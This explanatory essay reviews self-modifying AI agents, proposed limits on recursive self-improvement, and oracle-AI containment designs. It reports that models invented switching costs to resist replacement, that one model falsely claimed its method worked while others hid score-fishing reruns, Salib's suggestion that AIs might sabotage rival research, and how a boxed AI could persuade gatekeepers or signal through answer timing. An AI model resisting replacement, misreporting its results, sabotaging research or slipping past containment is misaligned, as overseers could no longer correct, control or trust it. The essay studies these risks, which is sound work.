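A partial ban might preserve some of the benefit. If a model's capacity (the range of patterns it could fit) is limited, learning theory can guarantee that a model that does well on enough examples will probably do about as well on new ones. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that an agent that edits itself keeps this kind of guarantee if and only if a single fixed limit holds for the capacity of every model its edits could lead to. Makers could therefore forbid only the changes that exceed some capacity. That would protect the agent's ability to learn from feedback, but not its goal.

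### An AI with an alignment problem of its own

The agents in these models know exactly what each change will do to them, but Salib, a law professor, considers an AI that does not. People find it hard to build an AI that is more capable than they are and reliably shares their goals. This is called the alignment problem. Salib argues that an AI considering whether to improve itself would face the same problem with the improved version, and so would have good reason to hold back. He writes of the AI's fears and reasons, but his argument requires only that the AI act as if it had them.

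An AI that makes paper clips might build a more capable AI and give it a copy of its own scoring formula. If the formula counts only the clips each AI makes itself, the two will compete for metal. The first AI could avoid this by retraining itself instead, so that there is only ever one AI and one formula. Salib thinks this would fail too, because of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns to pursue something that was only correlated with reward during training.

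An AI that earned rewards for making paper clips may have learned to value bending metal. After retraining, it might discover that casting clips is faster and come to value casting. The new version would score better on the reward formula but fail at the old version's goal of bending metal. In an experiment that Salib cites, an AI learned to open chests with keys where keys were scarce. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

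The old version could not simply copy its real goal into the new one. In a neural network, that goal would be spread across billions of parameters, and the AI would first have to work out how to read them.

Salib expects an AI's behaviour to depend on the order in which it becomes able to recognise this risk, improve itself and solve alignment. He argues that recognising the risk is easiest, since ordinary filmgoers can do it, and that solving alignment is hardest. An AI would therefore understand the danger before it could improve itself, and would put off doing so until it had solved alignment. He predicts that AI progress will plateau at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way", which would give people time to solve alignment first.

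The argument is weakest for changes that do not affect the AI's goals. Running the same program on faster processors carries little risk of a new goal, and so does replacing a slow routine with a faster one that provably gives the same answers. An AI could also make temporary copies of itself and delete them after each task. Salib accepts that faster hardware is fairly low-risk, though he notes that a mind running at a very different speed might behave differently. He also suggests that people might notice an AI building a chip factory, but an AI could attract much less attention by renting faster processors. Several safe improvements might together make an AI capable enough to prove that a more ambitious change is safe.

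Critics also reply that simple goals are easier to pass on. An AI that wants as many paper clips as possible could write that down and check whether a new version still wants it. An AI with something like the full range of human values would have much more to check. If so, caution about self-modification would slow the AI that people would most like to see improve, and do less to stop the dangerous one. Salib's point about unreadable parameters partly answers this, because even a simple goal may be hard to find in a network. The critics' reply is stronger for AIs whose goal is stored in one readable place, whether their makers put it there or they did so themselves in a redesign.

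Even if most AIs declined to build a more capable system, one exception could be enough. If each of 100 AIs independently had a 95% chance of declining, the chance that all would decline would be about 0.6%. Salib hopes that AIs could coordinate better than people do, perhaps by showing each other their code. He suggests that they might even prevent people from building more capable AI by corrupting research data or adding bugs to code, though few developers would consider that safe behaviour.

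Neither Irregular's coding agent nor the model that edited its own weights for Fan's team showed any sign of the hesitation Salib predicted. Salib could answer that these systems lack the lasting goals his argument requires. But he also reported that GPT-4, a much older model, could explain why a more capable AI would threaten a less capable one. Being able to explain the risk is evidently not enough to make a system hold back.

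### What carries over to trained neural networks

The agents in the theorems have an explicit utility function and use it to rank every possible change to themselves. Nobody writes such a function into a language model. Training adjusts the model's weights until its outputs score well, and whatever goals the model has are a by-product. We therefore can't tell from the theorems whether an agent built on a language model is hedonistic, ignorant or realistic about changes to itself, and it might not be consistently any of them. Irregular's agent looks most like the ignorant type, since it may have treated its own model as just another part of the software it was maintaining.

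Tětek and colleagues' result is probably the most relevant, because every trained network chooses imperfectly. Nobody knows the value of ε for a language model, so the formula can't be used to predict when a self-modifying one would go wrong. But the result is a reason for developers to retest such a system after it changes, and over long periods, because good behavior at the start is weak evidence of how it will behave at step 67.

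*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested motives more directly by giving models identical performance figures in two roles, as a deployed system facing replacement and as the proposed replacement. Biased models invented switching costs when they faced replacement and dismissed the same costs when they were the replacement. The bias was strongest when the new system was less than 2% better. This is some evidence for the resistance to replacement that Salib expects, but it comes from recommendations in invented scenarios, and a model that argues against its replacement might still be willing to retrain itself.

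A language model's goal can also shift without any change to the model. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents told to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. Recent models held to the goal well under direct pressure, but text already in their context could still make them drift from it. In the theorems, a goal is a formula that stays the same until the agent replaces it, whereas a language model's goal depends partly on what it has just read. A ban on changing code and weights does not prevent this kind of drift.

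## What is lost when an AI may not improve itself, and can its makers keep up with rivals?

The loss from a self-modification ban is the improvement an AI could have made to itself minus the improvement its makers can make instead. Nobody knows how large that loss is in general, but researchers have built coding agents that edit themselves and compared them with agents that people wrote.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

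Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a proof before it changes its code, and such proofs are almost never available in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. Its system starts from one deliberately simple agent, made up of a frozen language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a short program that gives the model two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then repeats the following cycle 80 times.

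1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores are likelier choices and agents with many offspring are less likely, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
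5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Keeping weak agents was useful. The best agent's line of descent included two changes that lowered the score, and later agents built on both. When the team removed the archive, so that each agent could build only on the latest version, one bad change made further progress harder.

On SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with tests that show whether a fix works, the agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes behind these gains would be familiar to any programmer. The agent could now view part of a file instead of the whole file, and replace one piece of text without rewriting everything around it. It also began making several attempts at a problem and having a model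 choose the best one.

Zhang and colleagues then put other models inside the first agent and the best agent, without any further search.

| Model | SWE-bench score in the first agent | SWE-bench score in the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The improvement is therefore code that an operator can copy, freeze and install around a different model. A bank could let an agent rewrite itself in a laboratory for two weeks, inspect the result, and deploy it under a strict ban on self-modification. The bank would lose only the improvements the agent might have found after deployment.

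The gains carried over less evenly between kinds of task. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the starting score. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the starting score, and some of that gain could be luck.

### How much could engineers have supplied?

On SWE-bench, engineers could have supplied roughly all of the gain from self-improvement. The best self-improved agent did about as well as the leading human-designed, open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, and worse than the best commercial agents. On Polyglot, it did much better than Aider, an open-source agent that its developers had been testing against that benchmark for over a year. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost a significant amount in model fees, so the main saving was probably in engineers'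 time.

Another of the team's experiments comes closer to isolating the value of self-improvement. The first agent kept modifying other agents but received none of the improvements itself. Scores rose early, then soon levelled off. An improver that stays the same evidently runs out of useful changes sooner than one that gets better. But the experiment does not show that the improver and the product must be the same program, since engineers could also have installed a better improver every few weeks.

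Later systems removed more of the fixed parts. In the original machine, people wrote the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and no agent could change them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two variations. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates a parent by how productive all its descendants are, and Live-SWE-agent alters its own tools while working on a problem. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points to a third system, Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified.

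*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that appears to have the strongest results from 2026. The original machine learns from one failed attempt at a time. The new system can also edit an agent using its attempts at several tasks, or by showing it how an agent from another line of descent handled the same task. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists the new system's scores as 78.3% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench, where the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 56.7%, and 93.3% on Polyglot.

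The newer system runs on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much more recent model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rise from 50% to 78% should not be credited to better self-modification. The scores are also coarse, since each of the 60 tasks is worth 1.7 points. According to Anthropic, models went from low single digits on SWE-bench to nearly the maximum score in about two years. Most of that progress came from companies training better models, and a ban on an agent editing its own scaffolding would not affect that training.

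### Drexler's case for separate services

Eric Drexler generalised this point in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that a self-modifying agent has little to offer once AI can do the work of AI research. The makers of a translation program improve it by gathering data, trying new designs, then training and releasing a better version. A separate AI service could take over each of these steps. As the services improve, they help build better services, so the technology improves recursively even though no single program changes itself.

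On this view, a self-modifying translator would repeat work that the development services already do outside the product, and it would be harder to test. Drexler's arrangement lets people examine each new version before release and gives each service a bounded job.

His argument works best when one improvement helps every user, as a better translation model would, and less well when a product has to adapt to something only it encounters. Tablan and colleagues' bank agent improved by keeping notes on its own conversations, and a developer serving thousands of banks might never write those notes. A ban on changing code and weights that still allowed notes would keep much of that benefit.

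Anyone who wants the ban in order to slow AI progress faces a more serious problem. Drexler's design makes self-modification unnecessary only because its AI services are free to build successors. If those services do all the research and people merely approve the results, improvement may be as fast as in a single system that rewrites itself. The design adds points where people can inspect the work and stop it, but whether they would have time to do so depends on how much of the research AI can do.

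### How much of AI research can AI do?

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

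The models do best when a person has set the goal and a test can measure progress towards it. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and tells the model to make the code run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

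In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

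Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models a task with less help built in. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes this test of whether a model can invent a training method as good as a recent human one that it has never seen. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method as a baseline and 3,000 hours of processor time each, with no internet access. The models had to think of an idea, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

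On a generous reading, Sol's method produced 35% of the human method's gain. It also made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of time and left out results that broke the terms of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all, although Fable 5 claimed in its write-up that it did. Sol's small success seems to have come from copying earlier methods it had access to.

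Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. A company using such a system would have to check all of its findings, which would use up some of the time that automation saves.

Newer models whose training data probably included the human method did not fully match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding the method without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several bad results. This suggests that implementing an idea is part of the difficulty, along with coming up with it.

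*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar pattern in two case studies. Agents completed all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on them rejected both results. A public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible offers more examples. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* counts Muon, a human-made training method that cut the time by 21%, among the deep contributions. AI systems helped with four recent improvements in the same contest.

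These results cover a small number of tasks and may soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that such abilities are getting harder to measure. For the models Epoch tested, though, the evidence is fairly consistent. Developers would have lost a great deal by forbidding researchers to use AI for coding and experiments, but little by forbidding AI to conduct a whole research programme alone, because the models were not good at it.

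### Improving AI together with people

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (December 2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster argued that developers should aim for AI that is good at doing research with people, from finding ideas to running experiments, instead of AI that improves itself autonomously. They expected this middle course to be both safer and faster.

Some of Anthropic's data fit the claim about speed. The company collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases. At 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So people and models seem to make different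 mistakes, and a team that could tell these moments apart would do better than either alone.

Keeping people in the research process limits how fast it can go. Suppose that researchers keep a tenth of the work for themselves and AI does the rest 20 times faster. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 10 days of human work and 4.5 days of AI work, so it runs about seven times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than ten times faster. A rival that also handed over the last tenth would run 20 times faster if its AI could do that work competently, though Epoch's results give reason to doubt that it could yet. Anthropic reports that its staff already cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, which is a milder version of the same problem.

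Co-improvement also lacks a sharp boundary. A rule that required only human involvement would let a researcher approve a hundred AI proposals a day without reading them.

### What current rules would cover

In 2026, lawmakers and one leading AI company began proposing limits on self-improvement, or on AI progress more broadly, though they mean different things by such limits.

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence by what a system can do, regardless of how it gained that ability. The definition covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The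 bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and people who break the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

Casar has since called for a narrower measure. According to Reason's November 2026 article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, he described a ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. Another member, Ro Khanna, planned a Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*.

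*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a November essay in which Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that recursive self-improvement is a range rather than something a company either does or does not do. At one end, a model writes code for filtering data, as models at AI companies have done for years. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human intervention or understanding. His proposed law would set the limit with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use a significantly more capable model to enhance future frontier models.

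Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, according to the commitment quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). The company has separately delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

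| Measure | What it restricts | Does it stop an agent from rewriting its own scaffolding? | Does it stop an AI from helping to build a successor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Systems above a level of ability, and advanced development until an agency sets rules | Only if the result crosses the line or counts as advanced development | Yes, during the pause or if the successor crosses the line |
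| Casar's narrower ban | AI that builds better AI | Depends on whether a better agent counts as better AI | Yes |
| Khanna's planned act | Self-improving AI, until safeguards exist | Probably | Depends on the definition of self-improving |
| Amodei's proposed waiting period | Using a much more capable new model to enhance future frontier models | Probably not | Yes, for 60 to 90 days |
| Anthropic's own wait | Using a new frontier model in research on more capable models | Probably not | Yes, for 14 days |
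| Anthropic's training delay | The start of pretraining for one model | No | No, but the successor arrives later |

A traditional self-modification ban stops an AI from editing itself but lets it build a successor, whereas the waiting periods restrict work on successors but do little to restrict an AI that edits itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, more than doubled its SWE-bench score while its model stayed frozen, so a rule about the capabilities of future models might not cover it at all. If lawmakers adopt Sun and colleagues' distinction between a model and the larger system around it, they will have to specify which of the two a rule covers.

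Older models may also continue capabilities research during the waiting periods, and a new model may still work on safety. Under Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities", a developer could advance in many small steps without triggering the wait. In estimating the effect, Lifland generously assumes that the rule would apply to every incremental improvement.

### Can a restrained developer stay in front?

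How long a lead lasts depends on its size and on how much faster the rival moves. If a developer is L months ahead at its own pace, and its rival moves r times as fast, the rival catches up after L/(r − 1) months.

| Rival's speed compared with the restrained developer | A 3-month lead lasts | A 9-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 30 months | 90 months |
| 1.5 times | 6 months | 18 months |
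| 4 times | 1 month | 3 months |

These leads are realistic. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), writes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Which row applies depends on what the developer gives up. A developer that only forbids its agents to edit themselves, while its engineers use separate AI tools to improve them, is probably close to the top row or better, because the improvements still happen, a little later and with more human work. A developer that gave up all AI help with research might be nearer the bottom row if the fourfold estimate from Anthropic's staff were right and carried over fully to progress. It probably would not, because experiments also need processors, and faster programming does not supply more of them.

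Anthropic's training delay falls between these cases. It postpones one pretraining run by at least six weeks, mainly to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei calls the delay very substantial in so close a race. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that it pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because the company's other research continues. He thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the delay.

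The estimates are easier to reconcile than they look, because releasing a product six weeks late can reduce sales while slowing research by much less than six weeks. If Lifland is right, Anthropic has given up very little of its technical position, but the delay alone also gives the world very little extra time. Most of the delay's safety value would then have to come from what the company does with those six weeks.

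The 14-day wait may matter more. Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For the 60-to-90-day wait, the median delays are about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

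Häggström, a critic of the plan, can hardly find words for how short he thinks 14 days is. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Six 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks, and less if older models kept the research moving during each wait. But leading US companies are about 12 weeks apart, so a developer could still lose first place if it alone adopted the wait.

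A rule that binds every rival removes most of this problem, and in June Anthropic said that it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. It also explained that verification is hard because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continues in secret may take the lead. A ban on self-improvement would probably be harder to verify than a limit on training. An inspector can in principle count processors, but would need access to the company's internal records to find out whether an AI proposed the experiment running on them. Amodei wants every frontier company to admit evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, and they could do some of this checking inside the United States.

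They could not do it in China without an agreement, and on this point Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and the AI Futures Project disagree. Amodei thinks that a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that the US should pause as soon as possible and try very hard for an international deal, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, far longer than the US lead could cover. Lifland is right that a lead of 6 to 12 months cannot cover a delay of several years, but that does not settle whether China would accept a deal or whether several years are necessary.

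A developer might also decide that it need not stay in the lead. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead partly because other companies copy a leader's safety practices, although he concedes that a company that is behind can still have this effect, less powerfully. Responding to that concession, Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing to set an example also induces its rivals to race, and that it could set the example from second place. A company that accepted this could wait longer than 14 days, as long as customers and investors continued to pay for a model a few months behind.

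## What is an AI good for if it may only answer questions?

When an AI may not modify itself, engineers can still make many of the improvements for it. Strictly restricting its actions leaves people with more work, because they have to do everything except the thinking. The best-known example of an AI restricted this way is the oracle, which may only answer questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) compared ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

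### Why an answer is an action

A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes an AI with no physical manipulators that exchanges text messages with people. Such an AI cannot rent a server or hire a software firm, so it cannot use several of Omohundro's routes around a self-modification ban, but it can still try persuasion. Yudkowsky tested this by playing a boxed AI while another person played a gatekeeper who would earn $10 by refusing to release it. He persuaded the gatekeeper in three of five games. Five games for small stakes are weak evidence of how often persuasion would work, but they show that argument alone can change the mind of someone with a reason to refuse.

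An oracle can also do harm without escaping its box. It might supply a brilliant design with a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody dares to switch it off. Even an honest forecast that a bank will fail may start the run that ruins it.

The companion paper still argues that oracles are worth building. A box removes the many physical means of escape that an AI with access to factories would have. An oracle's goal is also easier to agree on. Libertarians and communists would want very different things from an AI that acts on its own, but both would want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately. Some difficulty remains, because an oracle can mislead people by choosing which true things to tell them.

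The paper sorts the safeguards into three kinds, including capability control and motivational control. Capability control limits what the oracle can reach, learn or send. Its makers might seal the computer in a shielded room, reset it after every question so that no long plan carries over, or allow it only the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Motivational control tries to give the oracle goals that would not lead it to cause harm. Training good behaviour by reward is easier than writing down the goal behind it, but it makes the resulting goal much harder to check.

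Checks and balances are meant to catch an oracle that has already gone wrong. People might put the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate, so that a lie succeeds only if they all tell the same one. They might also verify a random sample of answers, chosen after the oracle has given them. If they check 1,000 and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%. This is reassuring about careless mistakes, but an oracle that told one carefully chosen lie in 100,000 answers would still pass 99% of the time. People can also check only the questions that they could have answered themselves.

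### Two oracles with less reason to manipulate

Stuart Armstrong later designed what he called a counterfactual oracle, which earns its reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose a hospital asks how many flu patients it will admit next month. After the oracle answers, a random device hides the answer with a probability of 1 in 50. If the answer is hidden, an automatic system waits a month, counts the patients and rewards the oracle for coming close. If people see the answer, the reward is zero whatever happens next. The oracle therefore gains nothing by influencing its readers, and its best policy is to give the answer that would be right if nobody read it.

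The hospital gives up quite a lot. If the oracle predicts 900 admissions and the hospital responds with a vaccination drive, the true figure might be 500, and the oracle had no reason to predict that. So it can warn of a problem but cannot compare responses to it. The question must also have an answer that a machine can score later without human help. Learning is slow, because if only 1 in 50 answers is scored, the oracle has to answer about 50,000 questions to learn from 1,000. The design also removes a motive only if the oracle pursues the reward its makers specified, which training does not guarantee.

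Armstrong's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, picks from a short list that people have written. A chemist might list 1,000 possible catalysts, and the oracle names one. The laboratory tests it within a week, and the result determines the oracle's reward. The deadline matters because an oracle that maximizes only this week's reward gains nothing from a plan that would free it next year. Picking from a list prevents the oracle from writing a persuasive essay, but also from suggesting a catalyst that the chemist has not thought of. Someone also has to make sure that every item on the list is safe to try.

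### How much can an oracle send?

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A choice among N possible messages carries at most log₂ N bits, which is a rough measure of an output channel's capacity.

| What the oracle may send | Possible messages | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| One of 1,000 listed answers | 1,000 | 9.97 bits |
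| Yes or no, at any second within an hour | 7,200 | 12.8 bits |
| 1,000 characters, using only letters and spaces | 27¹⁰⁰⁰ | 4,755 bits |

An oracle that may choose when to answer can send far more information through its timing than through a yes-or-no answer. Its makers can prevent this by releasing every answer at a fixed time. Small answers also add up. 500 choices from a list of 1,000 carry more information than the 1,000-character message. Resetting the oracle between questions makes it harder for it to spread one message over many answers.

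The number of bits in an oracle's answer is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. If a government asks an oracle which of two policies to follow, one bit is enough to decide the matter.

### A box that outputs one bit

In Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Yudkowsky takes the idea of narrowing an AI's channel to the world to its extreme. The article is a partly sketched dialogue between Alice, who proposes restrictions, and Bob, who finds flaws in them. Alice starts with an AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon that can only send answers by radio. Bob suspects that something much smarter than people would find a use for the chamber that people had not considered, such as influencing the radio waves through its own circuits. When Alice puts the AI inside three layers of simulation, Bob replies that it can still manipulate whoever reads its answers.

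Alice then limits the AI's answer to a few bits, sent at a set time, and proposes asking it which of two policies is better. Bob objects that an AI with the wrong goal could choose the answer that makes a hostile AI more likely later, and nobody could tell.

Alice's last design removes the need to trust the AI. People write down a theorem in advance, and the AI tries to prove it from the axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the usual foundation of mathematics. The proof goes to a simple program called a verifier, which outputs 1 if every step is valid and 0 otherwise. Thermite then destroys the verifier, and nobody ever sees the proof.

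A 1 is reliable even if the AI is hostile, because no amount of intelligence can make an invalid step valid. A 0 is much less informative, because there may be no proof, or the AI may have failed to find one or withheld it. The AI's only remaining choice is whether to withhold a proof, and it could in principle use that choice to steer research by proving theorems that help one project and withholding proofs that would help another.

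This design also gives the AI no means of persuasion and makes a ban on self-modification less important. The verifier checks the proof regardless of where it came from, so the AI could rewrite itself between questions without making a 1 less reliable, as long as the box contains the AI and the verifier works correctly.

### "Safe but useless"

Bob grants that the complete system might work but calls it useless. Arbital's *Safe but useless* compares it to a pair of scissors. Scissors that can cut paper can also hurt someone. Wrapping the blades in foam rubber makes them safe, and perhaps they can still cut clay, but that doesn't justify them unless somebody has an important use for cut clay.

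Alice suggests asking the box whether the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, is provable in ZF. She thinks the box could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob does not really dispute this. He accepts that some fields would be decades ahead if mathematicians had always had such a box, but he asks how that would save the world.

The standard here is what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, something decisive enough to protect the world from other AIs. On this view, whoever builds the first very powerful AI will soon have rivals, and one careless rival could kill everyone, so a safe AI that doesn't stop the rivals only postpones the disaster. In the dialogue, an AI that builds its own nanotechnology could keep other AIs from becoming superintelligent, at least for a while, but a list of theorems could not.

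Bob also doubts that the box would help much with research on AI safety. He estimates that it would have advanced his own field by a week or a month, because researchers spend most of their time working out which theorem they want and very little proving it. If Alice let the AI suggest theorems, it would again have a rich output channel and many ways to influence how people design later AIs.

This argument is strong if its premise is true, but it depends mostly on that premise. "Useless" here means "insufficient for a pivotal act", and almost everything people build is useless in that sense, including vaccines. Yet a chip maker can learn from a one-bit answer whether its circuit divides correctly. If governments or agreements between developers keep dangerous AIs in check, no individual system has to do so, and an oracle only has to be worth building. Yudkowsky could answer that the chip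 maker benefits only until somebody builds an AI that nothing keeps in check. That disagreement is about whether anything else will protect the world, and it can't be resolved by studying the design of oracles.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) accept much of Yudkowsky's worry but still rely mainly on proofs. Omohundro is also the author who called attempts to prevent self-improvement hopeless. They propose hardware that runs a program only if there is a machine-checked proof that the program obeys agreed safety rules. They would protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories early on, then the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them. If the whole scheme worked, it would come close to a pivotal act.

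It is hard to state what the proofs should prove. Tegmark and Omohundro leave this step to people, with help from AI, and consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But a proof of that statement would not stop a thief with a stolen password. They also want DNA synthesis machines to require a proof of safety, but nobody has a formal definition of a harmless molecule. Every maker of powerful hardware would also have to adopt the scheme, which would take the kind of international agreement that a pivotal act is supposed to make unnecessary.

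### What one bit at a time can settle

A commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue pointed out that the box is roughly equivalent to a good SAT solver, a program that decides whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a list of logical constraints. Many practical problems take this form, such as assigning crews to flights or finding an input that makes a program crash. The commenter added that if the AI always does its best, a user can get the solution itself through yes-or-no questions, by asking whether there is a solution that starts with 1, then, if so, whether there is one that starts with 11, and so on. A 1,000-bit design takes about 1,000 questions.

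A hostile AI could spoil the search by staying silent, because its silence would look like a "no". Interactive proofs offer a way to check the "no" as well. In these proofs, a verifier asks an untrusted prover unpredictable questions. Suppose Ann says that two brands of cola taste different, but Ben can't tell them apart. Ben secretly tosses a coin to decide which one to pour, Ann tastes it and names the brand, and they repeat this 20 times. If the colas tasted the same, she would have about one chance in a million of being right every time. So if she makes no mistakes, Ben can be convinced that they differ even though he can't taste the difference himself.

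Around 1990, computer scientists proved that a fast verifier can use this kind of questioning to confirm the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This holds even if solving the problem takes an astronomically long time. The result covers claims that no solution exists and claims about who wins many board games under perfect play.

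Users can then ask for the shortest solution, and for the first in alphabetical order if there are several, so that only one answer is correct. That answer may be a thousand bits long, but the question determines every bit, so the AI cannot use them to send a message of its own. Counting all the bits therefore overstates the risk of such a channel, and it is better to count only those the AI can choose.

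The AI can still refuse to answer, and it may need far more computing power to convince the verifier than to solve the problem. The solution can also be dangerous in a way the question didn't rule out. Having a verifier also doesn't address Bob's complaint that researchers rarely know exactly what they want to ask.

### What the Riemann hypothesis was worth

Alice's example is no longer hypothetical. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after running several independent checkers (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The checkers ran on an inert export of the proof, so any malicious code in the original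 files could not affect them.

That resembles the last stage of Alice's box, except that nobody destroyed the proof or sealed off the AI. Alpöge had exchanged ideas with Claude for months. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account, in which he guided the work to the right setting and Claude then far outpaced him. A one-bit channel would have made that collaboration impossible, but it might not have ruled out every result of this kind. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* article reporting that OpenAI obtained most of the results in its large October release from a single prompt each.

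Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that mathematicians had widely assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. If an expert was already 99% sure that a proof existed, a 1 from Alice's box would have given them only about 0.0145 bits of information. The verdict still had some value, mostly to number theorists, who had written hundreds of papers and books on what follows if the hypothesis is true. Those conclusions no longer depend on an assumption.

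Their real hope was for new mathematics. Terence Tao, whom Williams quotes, said in March that mathematicians value such problems partly because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Alice's box would have destroyed all of that. The Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize is likewise for a correct proof, according to *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026).

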